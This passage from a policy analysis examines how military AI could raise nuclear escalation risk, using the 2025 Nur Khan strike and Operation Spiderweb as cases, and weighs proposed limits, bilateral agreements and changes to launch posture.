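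Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different information. The case for secrecy is strong for thresholds, sensor gaps and the details of a model, but much weaker for whether a machine can raise the alert level or start a launch. A government might want its rivals to fear automatic retaliation, but they would then have to fear a launch caused by a false alarm as well as one its leaders chose. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years, so it did not get even the deterrent benefit.

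Fujimoto and Benz also argue that a state may be safer if its enemy's forces stay under human control, even if it has little trust in those humans. Each government therefore has an interest in convincing its rivals that humans control its forces. It could publish a rule that a machine's assessment alone is never enough to raise the alert level, while keeping everything about the machine classified. Rivals would discount the rule because they could not check it, but if the government published nothing, they would have no reason to doubt their worst guess.

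## How far the rules should reach: conventional attacks on nuclear forces

A government can keep every promise about its nuclear command and still face a nuclear crisis because of an enemy's conventional weapons. If the enemy bombs the government's warning radars, hunts its missile launchers or breaks into its command network, its leaders may fear losing the ability to retaliate, even though nobody has used a nuclear weapon. Two attacks in 2025 came close to nuclear forces in this way. Officials and journalists linked both to AI, but the evidence is patchy.

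### Nur Khan, May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 after gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile at Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. The base was one of 11 military installations India targeted, according to The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025).

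Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge this missile, according to NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React*. He was speaking to the Pakistani journalist Hamid Mir and called having to decide so fast "a dangerous thing", Business Today's *When India fired BrahMos at Nur Khan* (2025) reported.

Sanaullah's figure of 30 to 45 seconds is plausible, although he is a politician and Pakistan gains from presenting the strike as reckless. A BrahMos flies roughly a kilometre a second, so it would cover the last 30 to 45 kilometres of its flight in that time. A ground radar first detects a very low-flying missile at about that distance, because the curve of the Earth hides it until then. If this explains the figure, faster software would have added almost no time.

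Software could not have identified the warhead either. India classes the BrahMos as a conventional weapon, but CISS's *Crisis by Confusion*, a commentary from a Pakistani institute, points out that the missile's payload of 200 to 300 kilograms is enough for compact nuclear warheads of the kind India has tested. This does not show that India has built a nuclear version, but a radar track cannot rule one out. An officer or a program would have to guess from context, such as India's no-first-use policy and the number of missiles in the air. People's guesses will depend on whether they trust India. The commentary cites a Pakistani general, Kidwai, who believes that India's supposedly accidental missile launch of 2022 was a deliberate test of Pakistan's reaction.

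The evidence for AI in the Nur Khan strike is weak. Su and colleagues write in their later study that the BrahMos missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but they cite only the CISS commentary. Whether Pakistan used AI to assess the missile is unknown. Su and colleagues also mention AI-generated deepfakes, which spread during the fighting and could have misled officials even if no weapon used AI.

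They infer that such a short warning gives Pakistan a significant incentive to speed up its nuclear response with AI. That is a fair prediction of what Pakistani generals will want, but a faster response would not give them a way to tell a conventional warhead from a nuclear one, which they lacked in May.

### Operation Spiderweb, June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian strategic bombers with small drones. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the operation took 18 months to prepare, and SBU agents smuggled the drones into Russia under the roofs of prefabricated wooden cabins. RBC-Ukraine's *SBU unveils new details of strike* reported that the drones hit the air bases of Belaya, Dyagilevo, Olenya and Ivanovo.

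The SBU says it struck 41 aircraft. The list in Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* includes Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons, and A-50 early-warning planes. American officials estimated at the time that about 20 aircraft were hit and 10 destroyed.

It is unclear how much the drones relied on AI. In a statement quoted by Janes, a defence publisher, the SBU said that some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and that their warheads went off automatically when they reached their targets. Janes noted that the released footage shows software that can fly a drone between programmed waypoints. An autopilot can do this without machine learning. Janes thinks operators probably steered by hand near the aircraft.

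United24 Media's *Inside Ukraine's AI Drone Strike That Cost Russia $7 Billion* reports that engineers used aircraft in a museum in Poltava to train the drones to recognise bombers and strike them where a hit would do the most damage. Such training is technically credible, but the account comes from the Ukrainian side, which had reason to advertise its technology. It also does not show how often a drone found a bomber without human help.

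Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine seven months earlier. The new version put more emphasis on attacks from the air as grounds for nuclear use and explicitly included drones, as SIPRI notes in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). Russia also claimed the right to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear state that attacks it with a nuclear-armed state's support. It could have argued that the raid met these conditions, yet it did not use nuclear weapons. Losing bombers weakens Russia's nuclear force less than losing land-based missiles or submarines would, because those carry most of its long-range warheads.

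Ukraine's 2024 strikes on Russian early-warning radars received less publicity but are more worrying, because without the radars a crew may have nothing to check a doubtful satellite warning against.

### When AI works as intended

In most of the earlier examples, software caused danger by failing. Software that hunts nuclear forces causes danger by succeeding.

Some states protect their missiles by moving them around on trucks. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres an hour after a satellite photographs it. If AI sorts the images quickly enough for a weapon to arrive 15 minutes after the photograph, the circle shrinks to about 310 square kilometres, a sixteenth of the area. Roads and tunnels would change these numbers, and the weapon's flight time limits how far the delay can fall.

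Whether this threatens a state's ability to retaliate depends heavily on how many launchers it has. The table gives the chance that an attacker destroys all of them, assuming each attack succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 20 launchers | All of 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | Practically zero |
| 90% | 12% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |

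For a state with 20 launchers, an improvement from 50 to 90 percent turns a negligible danger into a serious one. For a state with 100, it would make little difference. But the attacks would not really be independent, because a decoy that fools an image classifier once may fool it every time. An attacker who trusted the 82 percent figure would therefore be taking a huge risk.

The numbers are illustrative, but they fit SIPRI's judgement that large and varied arsenals will probably remain relatively secure for now, while smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

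A leader who believes that the launchers may not survive an attack can build more of them, hide them better or plan to fire them before the attack lands. Only the last option is quick and cheap, but it also makes false alarms most dangerous. China has traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which leaves time to discover a mistake. The United States says China may be moving towards launch on warning, and Su and colleagues quote a retired Chinese missile-force officer, Yang Chengjun, as saying that China can already retaliate before enemy warheads land. Su and colleagues caution that nobody has directly tied this shift to AI. However, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing warned in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile launchers.

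Submarines matter even more, because a state that trusts them to survive an attack can wait out a doubtful warning. In 2023 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States planned tests of AI that processes sonar data to help track Chinese submarines. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, argued that AI and better sensors could expose American submarines too, and recommended mobile land-based missiles as insurance.

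Cyberattacks put a different pressure on leaders, because a victim who discovers an intruder in a command network cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to cut the link to the missiles. AI could help attackers find weaknesses in such networks. A leader who fears losing the link has a reason to give launch authority to commanders in the field, or to act while orders still get through. American and Chinese experts who discussed this danger also considered intruders from a third country who want to provoke a war. Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, describes Pakistan as already struggling with cyber threats to its nuclear command, at a time when military doctrines called for sudden moves from peace to war.

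Rivals have evidence that the United States might attack missiles before launch. The New Republic reports that the heads of the US Army and Navy called for such methods in a 2014 memo, and that a 2019 missile-defence review made attacks on launchers part of missile defence. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that other states would see this as a first-strike capability. The magazine also quotes Shanahan, who considers constant AI monitoring of other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing".

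It is reasonable to doubt how much of this is due to AI. Accurate missiles and better satellites had made nuclear forces easier to attack long before machine learning. AI may also help states hide their forces, for instance by designing better decoys. In 2025, two nuclear-armed states were attacked near sensitive parts of their forces, and neither used nuclear weapons. Still, the fear of a disarming attack can change a state's posture years before anyone knows whether the attack would work.

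### What existing approvals leave out

The general rules on testing, training, legal review and senior oversight already apply to drones, sonar software and cyber tools.

A drone like those used against the Russian bombers could meet all of these requirements. The bombers were lawful targets, since Russia used them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. Engineers could have tested the recognition software thoroughly, and commanders could have approved the attack, without anyone having to consider how losing the bombers might affect Russia's nuclear posture. Better testing would even have increased that effect, because the drones would have hit more bombers.

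Some of the texts mention escalation, but in terms too general to give an engineer or a targeting officer anything specific to do.

Governments could fill the gap by asking, as part of their existing approvals, whether a system working as intended could disable another state's nuclear forces or the sensors and networks they depend on. If it could, someone who knows that state's nuclear forces should review it. The question would be especially useful for AI that proposes targets, because a program trained to recognise air-defence radars may also list a nuclear warning radar, and an officer checking hundreds of proposals may not notice.

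An honest answer would not necessarily stop an attack. Ukraine had a strong reason to destroy aircraft that were bombing its cities, and its leaders might well have accepted the nuclear risk, but they would have known they were taking it.

### The two-tier proposal

Su and colleagues propose, as a general principle, extending the promise of human control over nuclear use to all nine nuclear-armed states. More specific limits on particular systems would follow, and states could add to them as the technology changed.

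Once the nine nuclear-armed states had told one another which systems worry them most, they could agree on technical red lines for parts of nuclear command and for nuclear delivery vehicles. Su and colleagues suggest coordinated national rules for conventional systems that affect nuclear forces, such as air and missile defences and sensors in space or under the sea.

The main advantage of setting separate limits for each system is that states would not have to agree on a definition of AI. A limit on what a missile-warning system may do without human involvement would still make sense after its software changed, while a limit on "advanced models" would soon be out of date because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. Separate limits would also account for differences between systems, since a rule written for a command network may be useless for a torpedo.

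In their later study, Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an early goal, as they understand that none is yet in service. The ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because a state could otherwise avoid it by calling its vehicle conventional. Russia would be the most likely to object, because of its Poseidon underwater drone.

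The proposal is weakest on conventional attacks against nuclear forces, like those of 2025. Its general principle concerns decisions on nuclear use, and neither India nor Ukraine made such a decision. Conventional systems would be covered only by national rules, which a government can change by itself. Many of the states that own these systems have no nuclear weapons and would not take part in an agreement among the nine nuclear-armed states. Ukraine is the clearest example. Japan could become another, since Su and colleagues think it may want cyber and electronic weapons that could disrupt an enemy's nuclear command.

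### Two sample limits

The specific limits are the hard part, so two examples follow. No government has proposed either in these words.

*Sample limit on targets: armed forces may use AI to attack or break into a listed nuclear warning or command site only if the head of government has approved that site by name.*

This rule would work best in a large air campaign, where software proposing hundreds of targets a day would have to leave out a listed radar until the head of government had considered it. States could list their large warning radars without revealing much, because satellites can already see them. A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan is a precedent. It bars them from attacking each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and they have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992.

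The limit would probably have changed nothing at Nur Khan, because India's leaders could have approved the target, and the base was near the command centres but was not one of them. The drawback of adding a protected zone around each site is that Pakistan could use it to shelter much of its conventional command, since its army also has its headquarters in Rawalpindi.

The limit would also do little about cyberattacks. An automated tool that spreads through a military network can stay within the limit only if its operators know which parts of the network are nuclear, and no state will give an enemy that information.

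Mentioning AI in the rule adds very little. A promise not to attack warning radars at all would be simpler and would protect them better. Outsiders can see that a radar has been bombed, but not whether a person or a program chose the target. Ukraine would still ask why it should spare an invader's radars.

*Sample limit on submarines: no uncrewed vehicle may follow another state's ballistic-missile submarine after identifying it.*

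An underwater drone can follow a submarine for a long time without tiring a crew, and a collision in a crisis could look like an attack. This limit addresses both dangers. To comply, a state would need software that can reliably recognize which submarines its drones must leave alone.

The limit would be hard to enforce. The submarine's crew might never notice the drone, and if they did, a complaint would reveal where the submarine had been and how good its sonar was. The limit also leaves out the seabed sensors, patrol aircraft and crewed submarines that do much of the submarine hunting. The sonar software tested by Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States could pass a submarine's position to any of these systems without breaking the limit.

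States could instead agree to keep all submarine hunters out of certain areas of sea. That would protect more submarines, but the navy better at hunting them would give up more, which makes agreement unlikely.

A direct limit on software that finds mobile launchers would be even harder to write, because the same model can find conventional missile launchers, which every army wants to do. Limits on conduct look more promising, and Su and colleagues reach a similar view. They expect states to resist blanket bans on capabilities and suggest rules for provocative activities, modelled on two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement restrained dangerous manoeuvres by ships and aircraft at sea, and the 1989 agreement covered dangerous military activities more broadly, including harmful interference with command networks.

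### Four ways to proceed

States could put such limits into the REAIM texts, a separate nuclear agreement, or bilateral agreements. They could also change their launch postures first and address the software later.

The REAIM texts could be extended to cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces. They already apply to conventional weapons and are open to states without nuclear arms, so they could reach countries in Ukraine's or Japan's position. The approval question about nuclear effects would fit into them easily, without requiring anyone to discuss nuclear command. Su and colleagues note that several sessions at the Seoul summit called for work on strategic security and concrete cases. But China, India, Russia and the United States did not endorse the latest text, and there may be no further summit.

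A separate nuclear agreement or forum could let officials who know how nuclear forces work discuss conventional threats to those forces in detail. It could also include all nine nuclear-armed states on equal terms, which the NPT does not allow. In March 2025, Su and colleagues at SIPRI thought a standalone platform could be valuable, but by October, Su and colleagues considered a dedicated forum unrealistic because the states had poor relations and differed so much in their use of military AI.

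Informal talks are easier to arrange. In September 2025 SIPRI held a two-day workshop in Stockholm on three scenarios in which military AI affects nuclear escalation. The participants came from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states and could not make commitments for their governments, but officials can learn from a good scenario which limits are worth negotiating. Even an agreement among all nine would leave out the non-nuclear states that can now threaten nuclear forces with cheap drones.

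A bilateral deal can focus on the danger between two particular states. India and Pakistan could extend their lists of protected installations to warning and command sites, or agree not to fire missiles at targets near them. The United States and China could start with encounters at sea, where both have accepted a voluntary code for ships that meet unexpectedly. Rivals can make such deals without trusting each other much. The United States and the Soviet Union reached their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea because neither navy wanted an accidental fight.

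Third parties are the main obstacle. No deal between Washington and Moscow would have bound Ukraine. India will hesitate to promise Pakistan anything that weakens its own position against China, a stronger neighbour. A state that is ahead in hunting submarines or launchers will want something in return for holding back, and its rival may have nothing comparable to offer.

**Changing launch postures first.** A state that gives up launch on warning gains time to discover mistakes, whether or not software caused them. It can make this change alone and without defining AI. Storing warheads away from their missiles is also easier to observe than a change in software, because moving them back takes vehicles and time.

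A state will wait before launching only if it expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack, and AI may be weakening that expectation by making weapons easier to find. Keeping forces at low readiness could also lead states to race to restore it in a crisis. Su and colleagues find that, if anything, states are holding on to launch on warning more firmly.

The argument for changing postures first is still strong for the United States and Russia. They are the two states that SIPRI describes as keeping forces ready to launch on warning, but they need that option least because their large, varied arsenals are the most likely to survive an attack. If the American president gave up launching on warning, the country's silos would become a more tempting target, but an attacker would still face retaliation from its submarines.

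The same advice is less convincing for a state with 20 launchers and a neighbour that can find them. Pakistan would first want some assurance about Indian strikes, and China would want some about American tracking of its launchers and submarines. For them, a change of posture would probably have to be agreed together with a limit on conventional attacks, so bilateral talks are the natural place to start.
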